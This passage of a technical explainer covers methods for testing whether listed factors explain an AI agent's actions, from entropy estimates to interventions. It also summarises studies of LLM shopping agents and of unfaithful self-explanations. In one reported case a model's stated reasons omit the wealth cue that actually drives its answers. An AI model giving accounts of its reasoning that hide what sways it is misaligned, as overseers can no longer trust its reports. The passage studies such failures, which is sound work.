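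At the other extreme, finely graded factors make a counting table useless. If a detector's score for "pedestrian ahead" has six decimal places, almost every recorded step has its own score, so the score will appear to determine the action whether or not it does. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes the same failure in estimates based on counting how many examples fall in each region of a neural network's input space. As the number of occupied regions approaches the number of samples, the estimate approaches the full entropy of the labels, even if the network has learned nothing, and standard corrections don't fix this. The paper therefore reports the ratio of occupied regions to samples alongside each estimate. A table of factor combinations would benefit from a similar ratio of distinct combinations to recorded steps.

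### Shuffling, held-out data and splitting by episode

A shuffled control measures the spurious information instead of calculating it. The engineer randomly reassigns the recorded actions among the steps, which breaks any connection with the factors, and then estimates the information again. Neuroscientists do this to find out what a brain cell's activity encodes. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* shuffled the data 100 times for each cell and took the average shuffled information as the bias. It counted a cell as informative only if the cell's real information exceeded the highest of the 100 shuffled values.

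Subtracting the shuffled average also requires many samples. In the simulations in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, it worked well with more than about four samples per cell of the table. By that standard, the ten factors would need over 16,000 samples. The remaining error was mostly downward. The upward bias is larger when there is less real information, and shuffled data contain none, so the subtraction tends to remove too much. Shuffling is more dependable for testing whether the factors carry any information than for correcting the size of the share.

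A counting table is itself a decoder that gives each action the frequency it had in the recordings, and the plug-in estimate of H(A|F) is this decoder's log loss on its own training data. Measuring the loss on held-out data instead restores the lower bound. The frequencies must first be smoothed, for example by adding 1 to every count, because otherwise a single action in the new data that never occurred with the same combination of factors in training makes the loss infinite. With the ten irrelevant factors, the smoothed table would do worse on new data than a guess from the overall action frequencies, so the estimated share would be negative. A negative share means that the decoder has overfitted, and the engineer can conclude only that the true share is at least zero.

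The held-out steps must come from episodes that aren't used for training. Suppose the delivery robot waits thirty seconds at a red light while its camera records ten frames a second, producing 300 nearly identical observations, all with the action "stop". If the engineer randomly assigns individual frames to training and testing, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training data. A flexible decoder can then do well on the test by memorising the training episodes, even if the factors would be useless on a new street. Assigning each whole episode to either training or testing prevents this.

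Repeated frames also undermine the other remedies. Bâ's formula assumes independent samples, but 5,000 frames from fifty deliveries contain far less independent evidence than 5,000 separate situations. Shuffling individual frames breaks up the long runs of identical actions, so the control understates how much information chance can produce. Pairing the factors of one episode with the actions of another keeps those runs intact, provided the episodes are of similar length and don't all follow the same sequence.

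### The completeness score

Much of the research on concept explanations measures accuracy instead of information. The completeness score, which compares a predictor that sees only the concepts with the full model, comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They split a trained network into a first part, which turns the input x into activations, and a second part, which turns the activations into a predicted label ŷ(x). A function g tries to rebuild the activations from the concept scores, and the second part of the network then predicts a label ŷ_g(x) from the rebuilt activations. The completeness score is

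η = (sup_g P[y = ŷ_g(x)] − a_r) / (P[y = ŷ(x)] − a_r),

where y is the correct label, sup_g means the best result over all functions g, and a_r is the accuracy of random prediction. Concepts that allow no better than random prediction score 0, and concepts that match the network's accuracy score 1. In their experiments g is a small neural network with 500 hidden units, so a low score may again be due to a weak predictor.

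The target y is the correct label, so η measures how well the concepts predict that label compared with the network, which can differ from how well they explain what the network does. In one experiment, four concepts scored 0.97 for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. If chance is 50%, predictions from the concepts were correct for about 89% of reviews. With that same score, they could match the network's predictions on anywhere from 79% of reviews, if the two sets of mistakes didn't overlap, to 99%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

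For an agent there is often no correct action to compare with, and the question is about what the agent does anyway. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the correct label with the model's own output. They point out that whether an applicant repaid a loan is irrelevant to how the applicant's profession influenced the model's decision. With the agent's action as the target, the accuracy in the numerator becomes the agreement rate, the proportion of situations in which the prediction from the factors matches the agent's action. For a deterministic agent the accuracy in the denominator becomes 1, so

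η = (agreement rate − a_r) / (1 − a_r).

For a stochastic agent, the denominator contains the best accuracy possible from the whole observation. For the delivery robot that flips 10% of its actions, this accuracy is 90%. Predicting from signal and pedestrian together is also 90% accurate, so these two factors score 1, just as they explain 100% of the explainable part of the entropy.

Accuracy has the same weakness as a measure when the target changes. Feng and colleagues prove that, when the model has two outputs, the best accuracy obtainable from one yes/no concept depends only on how strongly the outputs favour one option at each value of the concept. With a_r at 50%, the delivery robot's signal still scores no better than an empty list. If a_r is set to 75%, the accuracy of always predicting "stop", the empty list correctly scores 0, but the signal also scores 0.

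### Early scores from GCExplainer

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) applied a simplified completeness score to graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected points (nodes) or the individual nodes. It groups a model's activations into clusters and treats each cluster as a concept, which people interpret by looking at examples. A decision tree then predicts the label from the cluster, and the tree's accuracy is the score. The score is not corrected for chance or divided by the model's accuracy.

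| Dataset | Contents | Model accuracy | Completeness score | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-BINARY | discussion threads | 0.899 | 0.967 | +0.068 |
| BA-Grid | artificial graph | 0.952 | 1.000 | +0.048 |
| Tree-Grid | artificial graph | 0.957 | 0.965 | +0.008 |
| BA-Shapes | artificial graph | 0.956 | 0.964 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Cycles | artificial graph | 0.955 | 0.949 | −0.006 |
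| Mutagenicity | molecules | 0.869 | 0.713 | −0.156 |
| BA-Community | artificial graph | 0.990 | 0.678 | −0.312 |

The seven completeness scores average 0.891, although the paper's abstract gives 0.753.

These scores are hard to compare without a correction for chance. In BA-Shapes, 300 of the 700 nodes (43%) belong to the largest class, so always guessing that class would score about 0.43. Several of the least successful clusterings that Magister and colleagues tried scored 0.431. For Mutagenicity, they conclude from the score of 0.713 that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset. But there are only two classes, and with chance at 50%, the chance-corrected score of Yeh and colleagues would be (0.713 − 0.5)/(0.869 − 0.5), or 0.58.

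On four datasets the score is higher than the model's accuracy. For BA-Shapes, Magister and colleagues take this as a sign that the concept set is complete. But if the decision tree is predicting correct labels, a score above the model's accuracy means that the tree and the model sometimes disagree, so the concepts can't account for everything the model does.

### Bounds from reconstruction error

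Kůr and colleagues avoid the correct label by measuring how closely the concepts can reproduce the model's outputs. They also split the model f into a first part h, which produces activations, and a second part g, which turns them into outputs (this g is part of the model, unlike the one above). An encoder E computes concept values from the activations, and a map D rebuilds the activations from the concept values. This gives three errors, each the root mean square of a difference over the same distribution of inputs:

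- The reconstruction error, RE, compares the original activations with the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error, FE, compares the model's outputs with the outputs that g produces from the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error, MCE, compares the model's outputs with the best approximation that any function of the concept values could produce.

Their result is

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE.

The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and applying g is one way to compute outputs from the concepts, and the best way can't have a larger error. The second assumes g is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning a change in the activations changes the output by at most L times as much. If the reconstruction is perfect, all three errors are zero and this assumption isn't needed.

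In practice the second bound is loose. Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of finding concepts on ResNet-50, an image classifier. The fidelity error was about a quarter of L · RE when they split the network just before its final layer, and about a tenth when they split it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error was in directions that barely affect the output. They couldn't calculate MCE, which requires searching through all functions, so they trained predictors on the concept values and measured the predictors' error on held-out images. Like a decoder's log loss, this error is only an upper limit on what is missing. The trained predictors reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%.

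A small reconstruction error guarantees that little is missing from the concepts, but the error can be large even when little is missing. For example, "signal red" and "pedestrian ahead" could determine every action the delivery robot takes, but they couldn't rebuild its activations if those also represented shopfronts and the weather. The theorem requires a map that rebuilds the activations, so it doesn't apply directly to a list of factors that a person has written down. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean anything to people. Concept values could reproduce the model's outputs perfectly because of leakage, which a later section covers.

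For agents, the size of the output error can be misleading as well. If an agent chooses the highest-scoring action, and "stop" scores 2.01 while "go" scores 2.00, an error of 0.02 is enough to change the action. An error of 1 makes no difference when the scores are 9 and 2.

### From agreement rates to entropy

Agreement rates count reversed actions directly, and some studies of game-playing agents report them. Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, converts an agreement rate into a limit on the remaining entropy. Suppose someone predicts one of k actions from the factors and is wrong with probability e. The remaining uncertainty about the action has two parts. Learning whether the prediction was right settles at most h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. If it was wrong, k − 1 actions are left, which adds at most log₂(k − 1) bits in a fraction e of cases.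 So

H(A|F) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(k − 1).

With four actions and 90% agreement, the limit is 0.469 + 0.158 = 0.627 bits. If the four actions are equally common, the factors explain at least (2 − 0.627)/2, or 69%, of the action entropy. If the agent takes one action 90% of the time and splits the rest equally among the other three, the action entropy is also 0.627 bits, so the lower bound on the explained share is zero.

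Agents with the same agreement rate can have different explained shares even when their action entropies are equal. For example, suppose two agents each take four actions equally often, and an observer can predict either agent's action from the factors 80% of the time. For the first agent, whatever values the factors take, the most likely action has probability 80% and the other three have 6.7% each. That leaves 1.04 bits of uncertainty, so the factors explain 48%. For the second, the factors determine the action in 60% of situations and leave two actions equally likely in the other 40%. That leaves 0.4 bits, so the factors explain 80%.

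These two agents are the extremes. The first reaches Fano's limit, and the second reaches the lower limit on the remaining entropy, which is 2e bits when e is the error rate of the best possible prediction. An agreement rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any share between 48% and 80% for agents of this kind. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the factors reveal exactly when a prediction is safe, as the second agent's do and the first agent's never do.

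Fano's inequality is also a useful check on an overconfident decoder. Suppose an agent has four equally common actions, and a decoder gives the action it predicts a probability of 99.97% and each of the others 0.01%, but is right only 90% of the time. Each mistake has a log loss of 13.3 bits, so the average log loss is 1.33 bits and the estimated share is 34%. By Fano's inequality, the 90% agreement rate alone guarantees a share of at least 69%. Lowering the decoder's confidence to 90% would reduce its log loss to 0.627 bits and raise the estimated share to 69%.

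## Testing factors by intervention

In recordings of the delivery robot, the kerb lamp is on exactly when the signal is red. A decoder that receives only "lamp on" and "pedestrian ahead" therefore predicts every action, and the two factors explain 100% of the action entropy. But if a mechanic switches the lamp on while the signal is green and the road is clear, the robot keeps driving.

More recordings would not reveal the mistake. A second robot that reads the lamp and ignores the signal would produce identical recordings on this street, so any number calculated from them, including a decoder's log loss, would be the same for both robots. But lamp and pedestrian are a complete list of factors only for the second robot. Recorded data therefore cannot establish causal sufficiency, which depends on what the robot would do in combinations that the recordings don't contain, such as a lit lamp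 beside a green signal.

Accidents such as a burnt-out bulb could eventually produce enough of the missing combinations to tell the two robots apart, but an intervention creates them deliberately.

### Causal entropy and causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, adapt mutual information to interventions. Someone sets a variable X to values drawn at random from a chosen distribution X′, which they call the intervention protocol. The causal entropy of Y is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average:

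H_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)) = Σ p_X′(x) H(Y | do(X = x)).

The causal information gain is the drop from the original entropy:

I_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)).

Suppose a tester sets the delivery robot's signal to red half the time and green half the time. The action's entropy then averages 0.5 bits across the two settings, the same as when the tester only observes the signal, so the signal's causal information gain equals its mutual information with the action, 0.311 bits. If the tester sets the lamp instead, the action's entropy stays at 0.811 bits whether the lamp is on or off. The lamp's causal information gain is therefore 0, although its mutual information with the action is also 0.311 bits.

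Simoes and colleagues use an ice-cream shop to make the same point. Warm weather raises sales and also makes people wear shorts. The number of people in shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, and advertising has only 0.41, so a shopkeeper who relied on this measure would try to raise sales by handing out shorts. The causal information gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

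They prove that if no setting of X changes the probabilities of Y, the gain is zero under every protocol. A nonzero gain is therefore proof that X has a causal effect on Y. The gain also depends on direction, since of any two variables in a structural causal model, at least one has zero gain about the other. For example, setting the signal gives 1 bit about the lamp, while setting the lamp gives nothing about the signal.

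A factor can affect the action even when the gain is zero, because two different distributions can have the same entropy. Suppose the first lamp in the warehouse is always on and the second is on 30% of the time. The warehouse robot turns left when exactly one lamp is lit, which is 70% of the time. With the first lamp switched off, it would turn left 30% of the time. The first lamp affects the robot's action, but the entropy is 0.881 bits in both cases, so the gain is zero.

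*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, by the same researchers, shows that the gain can even be negative. Its example has the same form as the delivery robot on a street where the signal is red 90% of the time. The robot stops 95% of the time, so its action entropy is 0.286 bits. (The paper prints 2.04 bits, which is impossible for a variable with two values, but the conclusion holds.) If a tester sets the signal to red and green equally often, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the gain is −0.214 bits. The signal still influences the robot just as much, but the gain is negative because the tester sets the signal to green, where the robot's action is uncertain, far more often than green occurs on the street.

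More surprisingly, control need not weaken along a causal chain. Suppose a robot stops only for red signals, and the signal is red half the time. To the robot's camera, a red signal is equally likely to look bright or faded, while a green one always looks the same. The signal's appearance then has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and the robot's action has an entropy of 1 bit. Setting the signal to red reduces these to 1 bit and 0 bits. The gain is therefore 0.5 bits for the appearance and 1 bit for the action, even though the signal affects the action only through its appearance. Mutual information cannot increase along a chain in this way.

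The most useful theorem in *Fundamental Properties* for practical work is that causal entropy equals the ordinary conditional entropy H(Y|X) in data collected while X follows the protocol. An engineer can therefore set the signal by coin toss, record what the robot does, and train a decoder on the new recordings, taking all the usual precautions for recorded data.

### Information flow and its critics

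The negative gain arises from comparing the uncertainty on a street where somebody controls the signal with the uncertainty on a street where nobody does. Information flow, which Ay and Polani proposed in 2008, avoids this. As Simoes and colleagues describe it, it starts from the definition of mutual information as a Kullback–Leibler divergence and replaces observing with intervening throughout. If the settings follow a protocol X′, the result is

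H(Y | do(X = X′)) − H_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)),

where the first term is the entropy of Y while someone is randomising X. On the street where the signal is normally red 90% of the time, a tester who sets it by coin toss would see the robot stop 75% of the time. The information flow is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, whereas the causal information gain was −0.214.

The gain is the right measure of whether taking control of the signal would make the robot more predictable than it is now. Information flow is the safer choice for an explained share because it can't be negative, and dividing it by its own first term always gives a number between 0 and 1.

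Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed another measure in *Quantifying Causal Influences* (2013). According to Simoes and colleagues, they listed conditions that a measure of causal strength should satisfy and showed that commonly used measures violate them. Their own measure, causal influence, gives the strength of an arrow in the causal diagram. To calculate it, they cut the arrow, feed the variable at its tip random values in place of the real ones, and take the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the new one.

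The choice matters for the warehouse robot with two fair lamps. If a tester sets one lamp, the robot still turns left half the time, so that lamp has a causal information gain of 0 and an information flow of 0. But if the robot received a random value in place of that lamp's real one, its turns would no longer match the lamps. Each lamp has a causal influence of 1 bit.

Causal influence therefore detects factors that work only in combination, which the other two measures miss when a tester changes one factor at a time. But its values aren't shares of the action's entropy, because they can add up to more than that entropy. The two warehouse lamps have 1 bit each, while the turn has only 1 bit of entropy. For the delivery robot, signal and pedestrian have 0.5 bits each, which add up to more than the action's 0.811 bits. To measure the share of the entropy that a list of factors explains, a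 tester can set all of them at once and calculate the information flow of the whole list. The two lamps together then account for the full bit.

### Influence and sufficiency need different experiments

If changing a factor changes the action, the factor influences the action, but a list of factors that includes it may still be insufficient. To show that the list is sufficient, the tester has to hold the listed factors fixed, change everything else in the observation, and find that the action's probabilities stay the same. People often present evidence of influence as if it were evidence of sufficiency. For example, an operator sees the robot move off when the signal turns green and concludes that the signal explains what the robot does.

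The two experiments and the recorded data give three different results for the delivery robot. In the last column, a tester fixes the listed factors and uses separate coin tosses to set whichever of the signal, pedestrian and lamp are not listed.

| List | Explained share in recordings | Listed factors that influence the action | Entropy that the unlisted factors still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 38% | signal | 0.5 bits |
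| Lamp | 38% | none | 0.811 bits |
| Lamp, pedestrian | 100% | pedestrian | 0.5 bits |
| Signal, pedestrian | 100% | both | 0 |
| Signal, pedestrian, lamp | 100% | signal and pedestrian | 0 |

A list can be sufficient and still contain a factor with no influence, as the last row shows. The influence experiment detects such factors, while the sufficiency experiment detects missing ones.

Testers need to vary the other factors in a scene when they test whether one factor influences an action. If a pedestrian is in front of the delivery robot, switching the signal from red to green doesn't change what the robot does, so a tester who tried only that scene would wrongly conclude that the signal has no influence. If the policy is stochastic, the tester also has to compare how often the robot takes the action over many runs, because a single change in action may be due to chance.

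An experiment for sufficiency could run as follows:

1. State the range of situations that the claim covers.
2. Choose one setting of the listed factors, such as "signal green, no pedestrian".
3. Create many observations with this setting in which everything else varies, including features that normally accompany the factors.
4. Check that the listed factors still have their intended values in each observation.
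5. Run the agent at least twice on each observation, with the same memory each time.
6. Compare how much its actions vary between observations with how much they vary when the observation is the same.
7. Repeat for other settings of the factors. Report the worst setting as well as the average.

The variation in step 3 has to be deliberate. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* defines a quantity close to what is needed, the post-intervention mutual information. If a tester sets the factors F and only observes R, the rest of the observation, this quantity is the average of I(A;R | do(F=f)) over the settings f. But if the tester sets the signal and only observes the lamp, the lamp will follow the signal, and a robot that reads the lamp will appear to depend on the signal alone. The tester therefore has to change the lamp while holding the signal fixed.

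If the tester draws R at random for each setting f, the quantity to estimate is

H(A | do(F=f), R random) − average over r of H(A | do(F=f, R=r)).

The second term removes the policy's own randomness. For example, we can test the list "lamp, pedestrian" on the robot that does the opposite of what its rule requires 10% of the time. With no pedestrian and a random signal, the robot stops half the time, so its action has 1 bit of entropy. Its random flips account for 0.469 bits, and the unlisted signal accounts for the other 0.531 bits. With a pedestrian ahead, the signal makes no difference and contributes 0 bits, so the average over the two cases is 0.266 bits.

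Entropies estimated from a few runs are biased, so it is simpler to compare pairs of runs. Two runs of this robot on the same observation disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Two runs on different observations with the same lamp and pedestrian disagree 34% of the time on average. For the list "signal, pedestrian", both rates are 18%. Estimating the difference between the two rates takes only two runs per observation, and the estimate is unbiased if the observations are independent.

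No finite number of trials can prove that a list of factors is sufficient. If a deterministic agent's action stays the same in 300 independently varied observations, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such observations would change it. This estimate applies only to the kinds of variation the tester included.

### Changing a factor without changing anything else

In a simulator, the tester changes the underlying state, for example by turning the signal green, and has the simulator render the new image. Outside a simulator, the tester can edit the image directly, such as by painting out a pedestrian. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes an audit called EDCT, which edits images this way to test explanations from models that process images and text. For agents that read text, a person or a language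 model rewrites the passage that mentions the factor.

One objection is that edits produce observations the agent would never encounter. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) raises this objection to saliency maps for game-playing agents. These maps show how much the network's output changes after a small intervention, such as blurring a patch of the screen. The game never produces a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may reveal little about normal play.

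They surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that cited saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state instead of editing pixels, using a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter set where each object is. In Breakout, they tested whether the agent aims for tunnels. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the saliency map's highlighting around the tunnel. This counts against the idea that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are, though the agent might still recognise one where it usually digs. Because the test compared saliency maps rather than actions, it tests the interpretation of the maps more directly than the agent's aim.

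They sort interventions into three kinds, which fit the experiments above well. A distortion changes pixels but not the game's state. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept of interest, as a sufficiency test requires. A "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but also changes others. For example, moving a player also changes its distance from every enemy.

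Working in a simulator only partly answers the objection about unnatural observations, because the test still depends on an unnatural scene, a lit lamp beside a green signal. That scene is a fair test because it could occur. A lamp can fail or a council can rewire it, so a claim that the factors are complete for real streets should hold for that combination. No list of understandable factors could be complete for all possible arrays of pixels, because specially designed noise that people can't see can change a network's output.

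Fat-hand edits are harder to rule out. A pedestrian painted into the robot's view might cover the signal, and rewriting a job application to change the applicant's age might also change its tone. The tester can measure the other named factors after each edit and discard any edit that changed them. To help detect the effects of unnamed factors, the tester can also make a control edit, which rewrites the passage without changing the factor being tested, and check whether the action changes anyway.

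Changing one factor should sometimes change others too. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines a structural causal model for each of three kinds of text, which concern disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction. When one concept is changed, the causal model also updates every concept that depends on it, and a language model then writes the new text. The random inputs, including a template and a persona for the writer, stay fixed so that the original and new texts differ only because of the intervention. The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs for the two texts.

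This measures the total effect of changing a concept in the world, which can differ from the concept's direct influence on the agent. Turning the signal red also lights the lamp, so the signal has a large total effect on a robot that reads only the lamp. "Signal red" would be a useful answer for a town planner, but it would misidentify what the robot responds to. To find out which factors in the observation an agent uses, the tester has to change one while holding the others fixed, even if they would normally change with it.

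### What shopping agents respond to

Agents built on language models are easy to test by intervention because an experimenter can rewrite what they see. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, to choose a product. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They ran 500 scenarios in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, randomising the products' positions and their "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and scarcity tags, and perturbing the prices, ratings and review counts.

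They then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product j a score V_j, the weighted sum of its attributes plus a constant for that product. The model predicts that the agent chooses product j with probability exp(V_j)/Σ exp(V_k). Adding a tag with weight β multiplies a product's odds of selection by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag had a weight of 1.060, which multiplies the odds by 2.89 and would raise a 10% chance of selection to 24.3%. The table gives the new probability after each change to a product that starts at 10%.

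| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Allouah and colleagues assigned the tags at random, so these effects come from the tags and not from the better products that usually carry them. Position also affected the agents' choices. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be about five times as likely to be chosen in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the two columns on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position only slightly reduced the effect, which persisted when they received a plain list without images. Explaining a purchase by the product's good rating and low price would therefore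 leave out the influence of position.

The experiment shows that these attributes influence the agent's choices, but not that they suffice to explain them. The fitted models have pseudo-R² values between 0.42 and 0.51. Even if these are McFadden's version, and so comparable to an explained share, they include the contribution of the product constants, which absorb everything about a product that stayed the same, such as its brand and picture. The models' prediction errors could come from randomness, missing factors or combinations of attributes that a weighted sum can't represent.

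In another experiment in the same paper, Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description and reran the same 200 page layouts, with every other attribute unchanged. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 for GPT-4.1 and 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A quarter of the individual rewrites had a statistically significant effect, and the largest gain was 23.6 points. Position, tags, price, rating and number of reviews are therefore not enough to explain these agents' choices, even with the product held fixed.

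Results like these are specific to one version of a model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

Measuring a cue's influence by how often it changes the agent's action barely distinguishes strong cues, because once a cue wins nearly every choice, a stronger one can't win many more. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, use prices instead. They show an agent two matched products, add a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one, and raise that product's price in steps until the agent chooses it only half the time. The price premium at that point measures the cue's influence. In 113,472 trials with seven models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, six cue conditions each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their premiums ranged from 1.6% to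 21.4%.

Their controls address some concerns about edits. One compares two neutral sentences, which should produce no premium, and another compares a cue with a neutral sentence of the same length. They also put the cued product first in exactly half the trials. This keeps a position effect from being mistaken for an effect of the cue, but an agent that always picked the first product would then choose the cued one 50% of the time and appear indifferent. Its choices would have 1 bit of entropy, all of it explained by position.

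### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Language models also explain their own answers, and an experimenter can check these explanations against the measured effects. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this in *Walk the Talk?* for models answering multiple-choice questions. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, citing age, skills and traits but never gender. When the experimenters swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time, again without mentioning gender.

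In the full method, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. Matton and colleagues collect 50 responses to each version. A concept's causal effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities after and before the change, averaged over the changes. Its stated effect is how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between causal and stated effects across concepts, so it is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their causal effects. The table shows the estimates with 90% credible intervals.

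| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

With 30 questions in each set, the intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o's explanations never cited the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, and always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. The model nearly always answered "undetermined" and attributed this to the question's ambiguity, but when the experimenters removed the mention of wealth, it often picked one of the men. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had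 taught the model to avoid such comparisons, which its explanations didn't reveal.

Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method, which holds all other concepts fixed, can fail when concepts are correlated. It also tests only the concepts that GPT-4o lists, so the faithfulness score could be 1 even if something unlisted, such as the order of the answer options, swayed the model. A high score therefore means that the explanations weigh the listed concepts correctly, but it doesn't establish that those concepts suffice to explain the model's answer.

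More recent work intervenes on the agent's stated reasons. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's written reasoning with a step that contradicts it, then reruns the agent from that point. *RFEval* (2026) inserts a counterfactual argument and checks whether the stance of the model's reasoning or answer changes. Such experiments can show that the written reasoning influences the answer, but not which features of the observation produced the reasoning. For example, a shopping agent could follow its written reasons exactly, even if a product's position on the page determined which reasons it wrote.

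## Sufficiency for one particular action

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the delivery robot while the signal is green. The robot stops, and a bystander asks why. On this street the signal explains 38% of the action entropy, but that share is an average over all four situations. The signal would be a bad explanation for this stop, because a green signal makes stopping less likely. Explaining one action requires a measure or definition that applies to individual actions.

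### Pointwise information

Mutual information is an average of values that belong to individual events. For an action a and a factor value f, *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020) gives this value, the pointwise information, as

i(a;f) = log₂ [p(a|f) / p(a)].

It is positive if f makes the action more likely than it was before, and negative if f makes it less likely. For the robot's signal, the values are:

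| Situation | Action | Probability of the action | Probability given the signal | Pointwise information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, pedestrian | stop | 0.75 | 1 | +0.415 |
| red, clear road | stop | 0.75 | 1 | +0.415 |
| green, pedestrian | stop | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.585 |
| green, clear road | go | 0.25 | 0.5 | +1 |

The four values average 0.311 bits, which is the signal's mutual information with the action.

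"Red" points towards stopping because it rules out the only situation in which the robot drives on. "Green" rules out two situations in which the robot stops, so it points away from stopping, which is what the robot did for the pedestrian. *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) calls such a negative value "misinformative" and notes that only single events can have one. "Green" carries 0.208 bits when averaged over the actions that follow it, and this kind of average is never negative.

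Once the bystander knows the signal is green, learning about the pedestrian raises the probability of stopping from 1/2 to 1, which adds 1 bit. The two facts together give −0.585 + 1 = 0.415 bits, the most any facts can give about a stop on this street.

Like the average, pointwise information can be positive for a factor the agent doesn't use. "Lamp on" also gives +0.415 bits towards stopping, although the robot ignores the lamp. To exclude the lamp, a definition has to state what stays fixed and what varies.

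### Reasons that guarantee the action

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines sufficient reasons for classifiers that turn yes/no features into a yes/no decision. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and removing any member of the set would break the guarantee. When the robot stops for a pedestrian at a green signal, the only sufficient reason is "pedestrian ahead". When it drives on, the only sufficient reason is "green and nobody ahead", because either a red signal or a pedestrian would have stopped it.

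This does not involve probabilities. The other features take every combination of values, including a lit lamp with a green signal, so the lamp never appears in a reason.

Being a sufficient reason is a weaker requirement than being a complete factor set, because a sufficient reason only has to determine the action for the values the factors had at that moment. For example, "signal red" is sufficient for a particular stop, but the signal alone is not a complete factor set because the action depends on the pedestrian when the signal is green.

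When an agent has many inputs, guaranteeing that its action never changes may require fixing a large number of them. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) therefore allows exceptions. It defines a set of features as δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when those features keep their actual values and all the others are set by independent fair coin tosses.

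For the stop at the green signal, the empty set is already 0.75-relevant, because the robot stops in three quarters of random situations. Fixing "green" lowers the probability to 0.5, and fixing "pedestrian ahead" raises it to 1. So adding a feature can make a set less relevant, which can't happen with a strict guarantee. The logarithm of 0.5/0.75 is again −0.585 bits. The two measures give different results for the lamp. Independent coin tosses break its connection with the signal, so fixing "lamp on" leaves the probability of stopping at 0.75.

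The coin tosses also change how common each situation is. On the quiet street, they would put a pedestrian in front of the robot half the time instead of 1% of the time. Using the street's real frequencies would avoid this, but then the threshold would have the same weakness as accuracy, because on the busy street the empty set would be 0.995-relevant for every stop.

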